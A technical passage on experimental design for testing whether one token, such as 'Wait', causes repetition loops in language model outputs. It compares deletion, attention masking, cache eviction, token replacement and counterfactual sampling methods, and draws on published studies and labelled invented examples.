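At temperatures above zero, a context has some probability of looping, and one continuation gives little information about that probability. If it is 0.4 with both "Wait" and "So", and the experimenter draws one independent continuation of each version, one will loop and the other won't 48% of the time. The experimenter therefore needs several continuations of each version. Pipis and colleagues drew 20 responses per problem at each temperature. For each problem, the experimenter subtracts the share of continuations that loop with "So" from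 the share that loop with "Wait", then averages the differences over problems. The sample size is the number of problems, so 200 problems with 20 continuations each are not 4,000 independent results.

Using the original outputs for the "Wait" rate halves the work, but it inflates the rate if the experimenter picked those outputs because they looped. Suppose every context has a 30% chance of looping whatever the token is. All of the chosen outputs looped, but only 30% of the edited contexts will, so the token appears to have an effect of 70 percentage points. Rerunning the unedited contexts as well would show 30% for both.

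Sharing the random numbers between the two versions can reduce the number of continuations. This relies on a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token *v* in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1, turns it into noise *g*(*v*) = −ln(−ln *u*), and picks

next token = the *v* with the largest *z*(*v*) + *g*(*v*).

This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in *g*, so the experimenter can give both versions the same noise at every step. Whenever the two versions have the same next-token distribution, they pick the same token.

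Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used this to compare different models on the same questions. Sharing the noise leaves the expected difference between two scores unchanged, and the variances are related by

Var(separate noise) = Var(shared noise) + 2 × Cov(score 1, score 2 under shared noise).

If the scores tend to rise and fall together, shared noise gives a more precise estimate from the same number of runs. On standard question sets, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples. The same algebra applies to one model with two versions of a text. Sharing the noise can be as simple as using the same random seed for both versions, because the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already works this way. The seed should restart at the first token after the edit. Otherwise,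 deleting a token shifts all the noise by one position and the two versions no longer share it. A shared seed also doesn't remove the rounding differences between runs (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

The savings may well be smaller for loops. Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved the benefit for single-token answers, but a loop can begin thousands of tokens after the edit. By then the two texts may have little in common, and the same noise applied to different distributions won't keep the outcomes correlated. A pilot run would show whether the outcomes are still correlated. If they aren't, sharing the noise is harmless but doesn't help.

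Shared noise can also help determine whether a particular output would have looped with "So" in place of "Wait", which repetition rates can't show. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for outputs whose noise wasn't saved. At each position, the researchers randomly draw noise from the values that would have produced the observed token, then run the altered model with that noise. They altered the model's internals, for example by editing it to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, but the same procedure could replay a looping output after a change to one word. With top-p sampling, the experimenter applies the cut-off to the logits before adding the noise.

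The answer depends on an assumption about the sampler, though. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two samplers can produce every token with the same probabilities and still give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. Gumbel noise is a natural choice but not the only one, and the choice can change the figure for necessity. If the repetition rates under sampling were exactly 40% and 15%, the replacement could stop anywhere from 62.5% of loops, if it never starts a new one, to 100%, if the loops with "So" are all new. The effect is 25 points either way, so under sampling it's safer to report the effect and treat a figure for necessity as dependent on the sampler.

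### Testing the token on fresh prompts

People usually suspect a token because it stood out in some set of traces, either by receiving a lot of attention or by appearing often just before loops. Some of that will be due to chance. If someone tests 50 tokens that have no effect, each at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The measured effect of the top-ranked token will also tend to be too large, because a token is more likely to rank first when random error inflates its measured effect.

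The remedy is to choose the token on one set of problems and test it on another. The split should be between problems because traces of one problem tend to share dead ends, and a word that happens to accompany one dead end would look equally suspicious in both halves. The experimenter should also use the first set to settle everything else that could be adjusted after seeing the results, including the replacement word, the counting rule and how to pick the occurrence. If five tokens are tested on the second set, a simple correction is to test each at the 1% significance level instead of 5%.

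## Removing the token

The most direct way to test whether "Wait" causes a loop is to remove it and see whether the loop still happens. This is harder than it sounds because a token influences later output by two routes. New tokens can attend to it directly, and they can also attend to the tokens that came after it, which may have copied information from it. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both routes for a stretch of text that a model is supposed to forget, and they also exist for a single token. Some removal methods block both routes, and others block only the first.

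A typical tokenizer splits the text "The sum is odd. Wait, that is wrong." into eleven tokens, and "Wait" is the sixth. An experimenter may want the model to continue from the last full stop as if "Wait" were not there. The main ways to do this differ as follows.

| Method | Can new tokens attend to "Wait"? | Do the model's internal states for ", that is wrong." still carry information from it? | Do later tokens change position? |
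|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it and rerun the model | No | No | Yes |
| Mask attention to it in all layers and rerun | No | No | No |
| Block attention in some layers or from some positions | Partly | Usually | No |
| Zero its embedding and rerun | They can attend to a blank | No | No |
| Evict it from the cache afterwards | No | Yes | Depends on the software |

No method changes the fact that the model chose the words "that is wrong" after it had written "Wait".

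### Deleting it from the text

Deletion requires access only to the text, so it works even on models that companies offer only as an online service. But deleting a token usually changes something else too. Without "Wait", the example reads "The sum is odd., that is wrong." Some tokenizers have a single token for a full stop followed by a comma, so the edit could also replace those two tokens with a new one. The experimenter can avoid this by deleting "Wait" from the list of tokens instead of from the text, but the model then gets a split that its tokenizer would not have made. Deleting the comma as well leaves a sentence that starts with a lowercase letter.

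Everything after the deleted token also moves up by one position. In most current models, attention depends on the distance between tokens, so the words of ", that is wrong." stay the same distance from each other but are one position closer to "The sum is odd." A shift this small probably matters little. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid whole records from three models, then closed the gaps in the cache without recomputing anything. Closing the gaps changed accuracy on 600 questions about the earlier facts by between −0.2 and +1.2 percentage points.

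The worst mistake, possible only with a token that the model wrote itself, is to delete the token and then let the model write it again. In the invented data, the experimenter cut all 200 traces right after "Wait". Deleting "Wait" at that point restores the context in which the model chose it. Under greedy decoding the model will choose "Wait" again, barring rounding differences, and all 80 loops will come back. It would look as if the token made no difference, because the model had put it back.

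One solution is to forbid "Wait" at that step, but the model then writes its second choice, so this replaces the token rather than removing it. The other is to cut the trace later, for example just before the onset, and delete "Wait" from the middle of the text. This tests only whether the loop depends on "Wait" still being in the context. If "Wait" led the model into an unproductive line of reasoning, that reasoning is still there and may be enough to start the loop. "Wait" may therefore have caused the loop even if the model still repeats itself after the deletion.

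### Single-token deletion on gpt-5.2

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted single tokens from prompts to OpenAI's gpt-5.2. The prompts were yes-or-no questions from CLadder, a program that generates causal reasoning exercises from templates. They ran each question 100 times unedited, then 100 times for each deleted token.

The model answered one question correctly in every unedited run. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about 0%. The question had only two possible answers, so the model was reliably giving the opposite answer rather than guessing. A second question was nearly identical apart from its variable names, but the model got it right only 8% of the time. Deleting any one of many different tokens raised this to nearly 100%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on superficial patterns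 in the questions.

The experiment measures accuracy, so it provides no evidence about what causes repetition. But the design would work just as well with a repetition rate, and it shows why deleting only the suspected token isn't enough. If someone had tested just one of the tokens in the second question, it would have looked like the cause of the wrong answers. Only the other deletions show that it wasn't special. A test of "Wait" therefore needs placebo edits too, such as deleting "the" or "so".

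Detecting a small difference takes more than 100 runs per version. If the true rate is 50%, the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues label tokens in their chart when the change is 4 points or more, so some of the labelled tokens may have no real effect. A fall from 100% to about 0% is far too large to be due to chance.

Testing loops this way would take more work. CLadder questions have short answers, and the deleted tokens were in the prompt, so the model had not yet generated any text that depended on them. A loop might begin thousands of tokens after the deleted "Wait", and each of the 100 runs would have to continue at least that far.

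### Hiding it from attention

Masking leaves the token in place but stops other positions from attending to it. If *j* is the target's position, the software sets the attention score from every later position *t* to *j* to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight *a*(*t*, *j*) zero. The remaining weights then grow, as they do when a sink is removed. *PeekKV* (2026) derives the exact change for one head at one step:

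new *a*(*t*, *i*) = *a*(*t*, *i*) / (1 − *a*(*t*, *j*)), for every other position *i*.

If "Wait" had a weight of 0.4, every other weight grows by two thirds. It follows that the head's output *o*(*t*) changes by

new *o*(*t*) − *o*(*t*) = [*a*(*t*, *j*) / (1 − *a*(*t*, *j*))] × (*o*(*t*) − *value*(*j*)).

Removing a token changes a head's output a lot if the token had a large attention weight and its value vector was far from the head's average. Even a token with a value vector of zero can matter, because removing it scales up the rest of the head's output. So part of the effect of masking "Wait" may come from the extra attention that other tokens receive.

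To avoid this, the experimenter can set the target's value vector to zero and leave its attention weight unchanged. The token then contributes nothing, and the other weights don't grow. But this edit differs from removing the token and can have its own side effects. Zhou and colleagues tried zeroing the stored keys, values or both for outdated records in nine models. No version both shifted the models' preferences in the intended direction and preserved their other answers in all nine.

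To block both routes, the mask must apply in every layer and at every position after the target, starting with the comma in the example. The model must also reprocess the text after "Wait" with the mask on. The result is like deletion, except that the later tokens keep their positions. If the model's internals are accessible, this is usually the best way to remove a token from the middle of a text.

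Blocking attention to "Wait" doesn't remove the token if it is the last one in the context. The model computes the next-token distribution at the last position, starting from the embedding of "Wait", the vector that represents the token before the first layer. Blocking attention doesn't remove this embedding.

### Blocking only some layers or positions

Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced a more selective mask, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", using only those that the model completed correctly. Then they blocked attention from the last position to the tokens of the name within a window of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J, and moved this window through the model. In the middle and upper layers, blocking reduced the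 probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The effect depended on where the window was, so testing only one window could have led an experimenter to conclude that the name hardly mattered.

Blocking attention to the token can also fail if it starts in too late a layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that switches to French after a certain Latin phrase. It finds that heads in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 carry the phrase's signal to the last position, so blocking attention to the phrase only in later layers would miss it.

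A knockout is therefore more useful for tracing where information from "Wait" travels than for deciding whether "Wait" matters. If blocking attention to "Wait" in a few layers stops the loop, that is evidence that the loop depends on attention to "Wait" in those layers. If it doesn't, the information may have moved through other layers or tokens. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a related method on reasoning traces, suppressing attention to whole sentences, but warns that this forces the model to process information unlike what it was trained on. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) includes a suitable control, blocking other connections in the same layers. For "Wait", that could mean blocking attention to another word that opens a sentence.

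### Zeroing the embedding

Setting the embedding of "Wait" to zero erases the word but not its position, and later tokens can still attend to that position. In the first layer of a model without bias terms (constants added to the queries and keys), a zero embedding gives a key of zeros, so every query gives it a score of 0. That is a perfectly ordinary score. If three other tokens have scores of 2, 1 and −1, the blank receives

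exp 0 / (exp 2 + exp 1 + exp(−1) + exp 0) ≈ 9%

of the attention weight, whereas a masked token would receive none.

The position also picks up information from earlier tokens. Its query is zero too, so in the first layer it attends equally to itself and everything before it, and each head gives it an unweighted average of their value vectors. From the second layer on, later tokens can attend to that mixture. The experimenter has in effect replaced "Wait" with an unfamiliar token, so a change in the repetition rate might come from the new token and not from the loss of the old one.

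### What eviction leaves behind

During generation, the experimenter can also evict "Wait", which means dropping the token's key and value from the cache. This takes little compute because the model doesn't recompute anything, and it can be done at any step, including in the middle of a loop. After that, no new token can attend to "Wait", but the cached entries for ", that is wrong." still contain any information they got from it. A mask applied only after the model has processed the text has the same problem.

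*KV-Repurpose* (2026) demonstrates this leakage. Each test prompt had a family name followed by a passage that didn't include it. The experimenters kept only the cache of the passage and reused it in a new prompt. The model reproduced 35 of 100 names, but none when the experimenters built the cache without the name in front of the passage.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much leakage can affect a model's answers. In one example, a text says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and later changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The model has to say who employed the creator according to the earlier records. With the full text available, Qwen3-4B answered 88% of such questions correctly. When Zhou and colleagues hid the outdated record after the model had processed the whole text, accuracy was still 74%. When they recomputed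 the later text with the record hidden and all positions unchanged, accuracy fell to 33%. In this model, most of the record's influence on these answers remained in the later tokens.

These were whole records containing facts that the questions asked about, so a single "Wait" might leave much less behind, but nobody can assume it leaves nothing. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that exact removal requires recomputing everything after the removed text. This is expensive for a company that serves long documents to many users, but it should be practical for someone testing 200 traces.

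Comparing eviction with recomputation can show whether the token also acts through the tokens after it. Suppose, extending the invented example, that the experimenter cuts each of the 200 traces just before the onset (or at the matching position in a trace that didn't loop) and lets the model continue. Without any edit, 80 traces loop, compared with 76 when the experimenter evicts "Wait" at the cut and 50 when they mask "Wait" throughout and recompute the later text. Blocking direct attention from the cut onwards therefore removes a net 4 loops, and also removing what the later tokens had picked up from "Wait" removes another 26. Someone who had tried only eviction would have concluded that the token was nearly irrelevant. The 4 and the 26 don't measure each route's separate share of the effect, though, because either route may partly make up for the loss of the other.

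If the target is among the first few tokens of the text, evicting it may remove an attention sink. *BellowsKV* (2026) notes that nearly all recent eviction methods keep those tokens for this reason. Deleting the first token from the text and rerunning the model should do less damage, since the next token then becomes the first.

Removing a token can itself cause the kind of failure the experiment is meant to explain. When Zhou and colleagues masked records that contained a unit needed for the answer, two Gemma models ran to the length limit in 117 of 120 responses, usually after giving the correct answer.

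### LoopGuard

Eviction can stop loops very effectively without revealing which token caused them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, built a system that watches the model's output as it is written and prunes the cache when a loop seems to have started. It looks for three warning signs, mostly over the latest 256 tokens:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text compresses to less than 12% of its size.
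- The most likely next token has had a probability above 0.9 for several steps in a row.

If at least two of these signs are present and a further check confirms that the repetition persists, LoopGuard prunes the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some of the recent text without the repeated blocks. In the experiments, it could keep at most 1,024 tokens.

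Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts designed to cause loops. They call the set LoopBench, but it is unrelated to Duan and colleagues' LoopBench. In 300 of the prompts, the model had to extract names from long, messy news transcripts into a strict format. In the other 200, it had to interpret a story, correct itself, expand the interpretation and repeat. Under greedy decoding with a limit of 2,500 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B looped on 93.5% to 100% of the prompts with a full cache and on 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. An output counted as a loop only if it had little variety, compressed well and came within 20 tokens of the limit, so an output that looped and then recovered would not count.

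Shrinking the cache doesn't explain this by itself. Two other methods also kept only 1,024 tokens, one by retaining the first and latest tokens and the other by retaining tokens that had received a lot of attention. With these methods, the models looped on at least 97% of the prompts. A version of LoopGuard that pruned continuously instead of waiting for signs of a loop still had a loop rate of 79.8%. So what gets removed and when seems to matter, at least for persistence.

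But the experiment doesn't isolate any one token. LoopGuard removes entire repeated blocks along with much of the other context. The name-extraction prompts averaged 3,853 tokens, so keeping only 1,024 tokens discards most of the prompt. In the story prompts, the lost text may include parts of the instruction to keep repeating. If "Wait" were part of a repeated block, LoopGuard would remove it together with every other word in the block, and the result would look the same whether or not "Wait" had caused the repetition.

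The experiment also provides little evidence about how loops start, because LoopGuard acts only after repetition has begun. It intervened an average of 4.8 times per output, which suggests that one pruning often wasn't enough, perhaps because whatever had started the loop was still in the context.

To test one token this way, the experimenter could let each loop run to the same point, then evict only the copies of "Wait" from the repeated blocks. In a second run, they would evict the same number of copies of another word from those blocks. If the first edit ended many more loops than the second, that would be evidence that direct attention to "Wait" helps sustain the loops.

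### Dropping repeated words during training

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that hid repeated words from GPT-2 while training it on Wikipedia articles. The method, called repetition dropout, applied to any short sequence of words that occurred more than once in a training text. Each layer independently had a 60% chance of ignoring every occurrence of the sequence, so the model could often still use a repeated word in some layers.

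They measured repetition as the share of two-token sequences in the output that were duplicates:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of distinct two-token sequences) / (total number of two-token sequences).

Under greedy decoding, rep-2 was 47.05% with ordinary training and 9.78% with repetition dropout, compared with 3.56% in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead gave 38.33%, so most of the improvement came from hiding repeated words specifically. Repetition dropout also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26.

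This is good evidence that learning from repeated words makes GPT-2 more repetitive. It can't show whether a particular word causes a particular loop, because training with different masks produces a different model. Suppose the ordinary model loops on a text containing "Wait" and the retrained model doesn't. Both models can attend to "Wait" equally freely, since dropout is switched off after training, but their weights differ throughout. To test whether "Wait" causes the ordinary model's loop, the experimenter has to keep that model's weights fixed and remove "Wait" from its context.

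Li, Lan and colleagues did something similar in a smaller experiment with an ordinary GPT-2. They took passages written by people in which a phrase recurs, masked its earlier occurrences, and measured the probability the model assigned to the later one. Masking noticeably lowered the probability of phrases closely tied to the passage's topic, but made little difference for grammatical words and stock phrases such as "pair of". "Wait" is arguably more like the second group, so an earlier "Wait" might do little to make the next one likely. But a few repeats in a Wikipedia article are very different from a loop in a reasoning trace, so this is only a guess until someone tests it.

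## Replacing the token

Replacing "Wait" with another single token keeps the later text at its original positions and leaves no gap in the sentence. Replacement also works on a trace that ends with "Wait", where deletion only leads the model to write the word again. But the result depends on the substitute as well as on "Wait".

### Choosing the substitute

Replacing a "Wait" that opens a sentence with "Hmm", "So" or "Table" tests a different claim in each case. "Hmm", like "Wait", signals doubt about the previous step, so if the model loops as often with "Hmm", the exact word doesn't matter. "So" is equally natural there but usually introduces a conclusion, which changes the direction of the sentence. "Table" makes no sense in that position, so the model may respond to the error as well as to the removal of "Wait".

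The invented traces can illustrate this, with the 30 loops already given for "So" and new invented counts for the other two words:

| Word at the target position | Loops in 200 traces | Repetition rate | Drop from "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 40% | |
| Hmm | 72 | 36% | 4 points |
| So | 30 | 15% | 25 points |
| Table | 14 | 7% | 33 points |

"Table" has the largest effect but is the hardest to interpret, because such an out-of-place word may itself have stopped some of the loops. The drop with "Hmm" could be chance. If 20 loops stopped and 12 new ones started, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about −1.5 to 9.5 percentage points. These data would therefore suggest that expressing doubt at this point leads to more loops than moving towards a conclusion, but they would be weak evidence for a claim about the word "Wait" itself.

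Even the 25-point difference between "Wait" and "So" doesn't show which word is responsible. A sentence that opens with "So" tends to state a result, which might prevent loops that most other openings would allow. Testing more substitutes would help. If "Now", "The" and "Let" all give about 15%, "Wait" is the exception, but if they all give about 40%, "So" is the exception.

A good substitute differs from the target only in the property being tested. The number of tokens is the easiest thing to check. A tokenizer may store "Wait" as one token but split "Hmm" into two, which would shift the later text by one position. Frequency matters because a model has had less training on rare tokens, so a rare substitute could change the output for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The experimenter should count frequency in the model's own reasoning traces, where "Wait" is probably much more common than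 in a newspaper. Matching the part of speech keeps the sentence grammatical, but it is a crude guide here because "Wait" is a verb that works more like an interjection at the start of a reasoning step.

The most useful criterion for choosing a substitute is probably its probability in context, which the model already computes. The experimenter looks for a token about as probable as "Wait" at the target position, but often there isn't one. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.92, no other token can exceed 0.08. The experimenter could test only positions where "Wait" and "So" are nearly tied, but the result might not hold where the model was almost certain to write "Wait".

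If the trace continues after the target, the substitute also has to fit the words that follow. For example, "So" may be likely after "The sum is odd." but fit poorly before ", that is wrong." The experimenter can measure this mismatch by using teacher forcing to compare the probabilities of the following words with the original token and with the substitute.

### Averaging over several substitutes

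Averaging over many substitutes makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, developed a way to do this for classifiers, as an alternative to replacing each word with an empty padding token. For an outcome *y* and position *i*, they compute

*p*(*y* without token *i*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *v* at position *i*) × *p*(*v* | rest of the text), with the sum over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary.

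To get the second factor, they hid the original word and used BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Running the classifier on all 30,000 or so possible tokens would take too long, so they skipped tokens with a probability below 1 in 100,000 and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

One of their examples is the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, which makes the comma appear to contribute to the positive rating. With "a" in that position the probability was 0.977. With "not" it was only 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a probability of just 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the weighted average. Across 500 texts, the average importance of words with no positive or negative meaning, measured as a change in log-odds, was 0.175 with padding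 and 0.053 with the weighted average. This is decent evidence that padding exaggerates the importance of such words.

Kim and colleagues also ranked words by importance, replaced the top-ranked ones and measured how fast the classifier's prediction fell. The weighted average did only slightly better than padding (0.497 against 0.528, where lower is better). The test may favour the weighted average, because BERT also supplied the replacement words.

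For loops, *y* would be "the output loops", and the average should leave out "Wait" itself. Kim and colleagues' formula includes the original token, which makes predictable words look unimportant. Suppose that in every invented trace the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6, "So" 0.2 and "Hmm" 0.1, and spreads the rest over tokens too unlikely to include. Without "Wait", the weights are two thirds for "So" and one third for "Hmm", so the average repetition rate is

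(2/3) × 15% + (1/3) × 36% = 22%,

and the effect of "Wait" is 18 points. With "Wait" in the average, the rate is 34% and the effect shrinks to 6 points, though nothing about the model has changed.

The weights can come from the model's own next-token distribution if the trace ends at the target. If more text follows, a gap-filling model such as BERT is better because it takes that text into account. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024) describes the simpler option of weighting each token by its frequency in a large body of text. This ignores the context, so "of" would get a large weight even where it would be ungrammatical.

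An average can also hide important differences between replacement tokens, so it is best to report the separate figures as well. The 18-point average combines a drop of 25 points with "So" and a drop of 4 with "Hmm". Only the separate figures show that "Hmm", which has the same function as the original token, made little difference.

### Replacing two tokens at the onset

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing loops directly when they replaced the first two tokens at each loop's onset with alternatives from the model's top two candidates. The starting rates match those they report for 200-token continuations of Wikipedia text.

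| Decoding rule | Repetition rate before | Repetition rate after | Share of loops that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (top-p, threshold 0.9) | 5.9% | 0.7% | 88% |
| Greedy | 26.6% | 10.8% | 59% |

They edited only the outputs that looped, so the measured rate of looping could only stay the same or fall. The figures measure how often the edit ends a loop but don't count any loops it would start in other outputs, like the six in the invented data.

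The drop looks more impressive under sampling, but the evidence is weaker because the new random draws could have ended many of the loops without any edit. An invented conversation in Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, shows the problem. A model says that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples again, the model thanks the user for asking and returns the question. The new colour may not have caused this change of subject, because the model also thanks the user and asks a question when it continues again from the unedited "blue".

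The experiment lacks a control that regenerates from the same point with both tokens unchanged. Per 1,000 sequences, the sampling rates correspond to 59 loops before the edit and 7 after it, so about 12% of the looping sequences still looped. If 12% of unedited reruns of those 59 sequences had also looped, the edit would have had no effect. If 60% had looped, that would be about 35 loops, and the edit would have prevented 28 of them.

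It is hard to guess which is closer to the truth. The text before the onset already contains one copy of the repeated sequence, so self-reinforcement makes another copy more likely. All five reruns of the OpenThinker trace from Pipis and colleagues looped again. But the Llama model looped in only 5.9% of its sampled outputs, so many of those loops may have depended on an unlucky draw.

Another option is to replay the original sampling noise after the edit. In the colour example, Chatzi and colleagues get a reply that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the original answer. They store the state of the random number generator at every token, so the noise stays aligned even when the edit changes the prompt's length. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same kind of replay to rewrite a student's text for a different score while keeping it similar to the original.

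That similarity is a drawback for estimating a repetition rate. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this procedure always raises the probability of the tokens the model originally produced. In a looping output, those tokens include the loop, so a replay will tend to preserve more loops than a fresh draw. Fresh continuations of both the edited and the unedited text are therefore better for estimating the rate.

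Under greedy decoding, a rerun without the edit would produce the same loop, apart from rounding differences, so the edit itself ended roughly 158 of the 266 loops. But the position of the two tokens at the onset may not matter. The alternative was the model's second choice, and it prevented the model from starting the next copy with the same words. Two second-choice tokens in the middle of the sentence, or twenty tokens earlier, might have ended just as many loops.

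To check this, the experimenter would make the same kind of swap at another position in each looping output, where the second candidate is about as probable as it was at the onset. If these swaps also lowered the rate to about 11%, there would be nothing special about the onset, but if the rate stayed near 25%, the onset would matter.

Lee and colleagues report neither control. They came closest when preparing training data, where they cut looping outputs just before the first repetition and had a model continue from the unedited text. But the full model wrote these continuations, while the loops came from a pruned model, one with some of its parts removed to save memory. They also don't report how many of the continuations looped. They conclude that repetition often depends on a few sensitive contexts near the onset, which is plausible but goes beyond what they found with greedy decoding.

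### Swapping one token and resampling

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced a design that includes both controls. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question once. At every token of the answer, they listed up to ten candidates with a probability of at least 5%, including the original token. They put each candidate in that position and sampled 30 continuations from it. The continuations from the original token show what resampling does by itself, and the swaps at other positions show whether the position being tested is unusual.

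They applied this to final answers rather than loops. In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer across the continuations was Robin Tunney, the correct answer. After the model wrote "Mia" as that token, almost all the continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" gave completely different outcomes.

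Bigelow and colleagues also searched for abrupt shifts in the final answers as the text progressed, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of questions with at least one clear shift ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. Some of the decisive tokens looked unimportant. In one mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. So an experimenter can't assume that replacing "the" or a comma will have no effect.

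For loops, the experimenter would record whether each continuation loops instead of its final answer. They should also count every continuation equally. Bigelow and colleagues' formula weights each sampled continuation by the model's probability of producing it, which would be a serious problem here because the tokens in a loop have such high probabilities. Take two continuations of 1,000 tokens, one looping with an average probability of 0.99 per token and one ordinary with 0.8 (both geometric averages). The loop would get

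(0.99 / 0.8)^1000 ≈ 10^92

times as much weight. A single loop among 30 continuations would make the estimated repetition rate almost 100%. Random sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so they need no extra weight.

Thirty continuations per token are enough to find large effects in a single trace but not small ones, because the difference between two repetition rates near 50% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The full design also requires a lot of computation. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens for each answer. A reasoning trace with 1,000 positions that each have one plausible alternative would require 60,000 continuations, and each could run to the length limit. Comparing "Wait" with "So" at one position in all 200 invented traces would take 12,000. A reasonable compromise is to test the target in every trace and add a few comparison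 positions.

### Replacing a repeated name

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", but the Pythia models rank "John" higher early in training. Pythia is a family of open models with versions saved throughout training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" with a third name of one token, which kept the sentence length and the position of every other token the same.

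The test used 800 prompts and an early version of the 160-million-parameter model. Replacing the token raised the share of cases in which the model scored the right name above the repeated one from 30.9% to 50.4%. On average, the right name's logit minus the repeated name's rose by 0.833, mostly because the repeated name's logit fell by 0.681. The right name's logit rose by only 0.152. Using a different third name gave a very similar improvement, so the result did not depend on one particular substitute. Changing a nearby filler word had a much smaller effect, so the result was not due simply to the text having changed.

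With Alice giving the drink, Mary and John each appear once, and the sentence no longer favours either as the answer. A model with no preference between them would be right about half the time, so the rise to 50.4% doesn't mean that the model learned to solve the task. The edit removed a bias towards the repeated name, but also the information that identifies the right answer.

That information becomes important later in training. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the edit raised the logit difference by 0.456 at the early stage but lowered it by 4.076 at the end of training. The same replacement can therefore have opposite effects at different stages of training, so a result for "Wait" in one model may not apply to its successor.

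Dahiya and Blondin state that the edit shows that the model is sensitive to the repetition, but not where or how the model uses it. The edit removes the repetition but also introduces a different word, so they don't claim that it isolates the effect of repetition from that of the name's identity.

To find where the model uses the name, the researchers had to change its internal activity. They replaced only the value vectors that selected attention heads read at the first "John" with vectors from a sentence that had another name there. In the early 160-million-parameter model, this lowered the original name's logit by 2.025 and raised the other name's by 2.257, so the heads were copying the name from that position. Replacing "Wait" in the text could show that it affects looping, but tracing its influence to particular heads would require this kind of experiment.

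### Keeping the token and replacing its surroundings

The reverse design keeps the suspected token and replaces the words around it. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated a sentence up to 20 times, keeping some tokens and filling the other positions with new random tokens in each copy. Their illustration is "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red" and "Apple juice is red", but the experiments used 1,000 sentences of random tokens and four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

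Even a single kept token became more likely as the number of copies grew. When two kept tokens were next to each other, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies. When other tokens separated them, it rose to only about 0.2, regardless of distance. Each time two tokens appear together in the context, the earlier one becomes a stronger cue for the later one, an effect Yan and colleagues call token co-occurrence reinforcement.

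They trace the effect to ordinary text. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again, and a model trained to predict such text learns this pattern.

Reinforcement could explain why "Wait" keeps returning in a trace, but a loop requires more than that. If every token of a ten-token sentence had a probability of 0.4, the chance of another full copy would be 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 10,000. Repeating a whole sentence has a much stronger effect. When Yan and colleagues repeated "Answer is A", the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

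Another of their experiments suggests that replacing a token with one of the same meaning can still make a large difference. They gave LLaMA-65B several solved multiple-choice questions followed by a new one. Hiding the content of the solved questions and their options hardly affected the probability that the model would answer with A, B, C or D. But this probability fell sharply when they replaced the option labels and the word "Answer:" with equivalents in the solved questions only, so that these tokens no longer matched the ones in the new question.

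The same thing could happen in a trace with three "Wait"s. Changing one of them to "Hmm" removes a "Wait" but also breaks the match with the other two. Comparing two other edits can separate these effects. Changing all three to "Hmm" removes the word but keeps the repetition, while changing them to "Hmm", "Actually" and "But" removes both. If looping continues after the first edit but stops after the second, the repeated opening probably matters more than the word "Wait", as long as neither "Actually" nor "But" reduces looping when it replaces all three.

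## Strengthening or suppressing the token

Removing or replacing "Wait" only compares the text with and without the token. A graded test weakens or strengthens the token in several steps. If "Wait" causes the repetition, the repetition rate should fall as the token gets weaker and rise as it gets stronger. An edit that merely disturbs the model might also lower the rate, but there is no obvious reason why it would lower the rate when the token is weakened and raise it when the token is strengthened.

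### Scaling the attention scores

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, multiply a token's attention scores by a constant before the softmax, in every head and layer:

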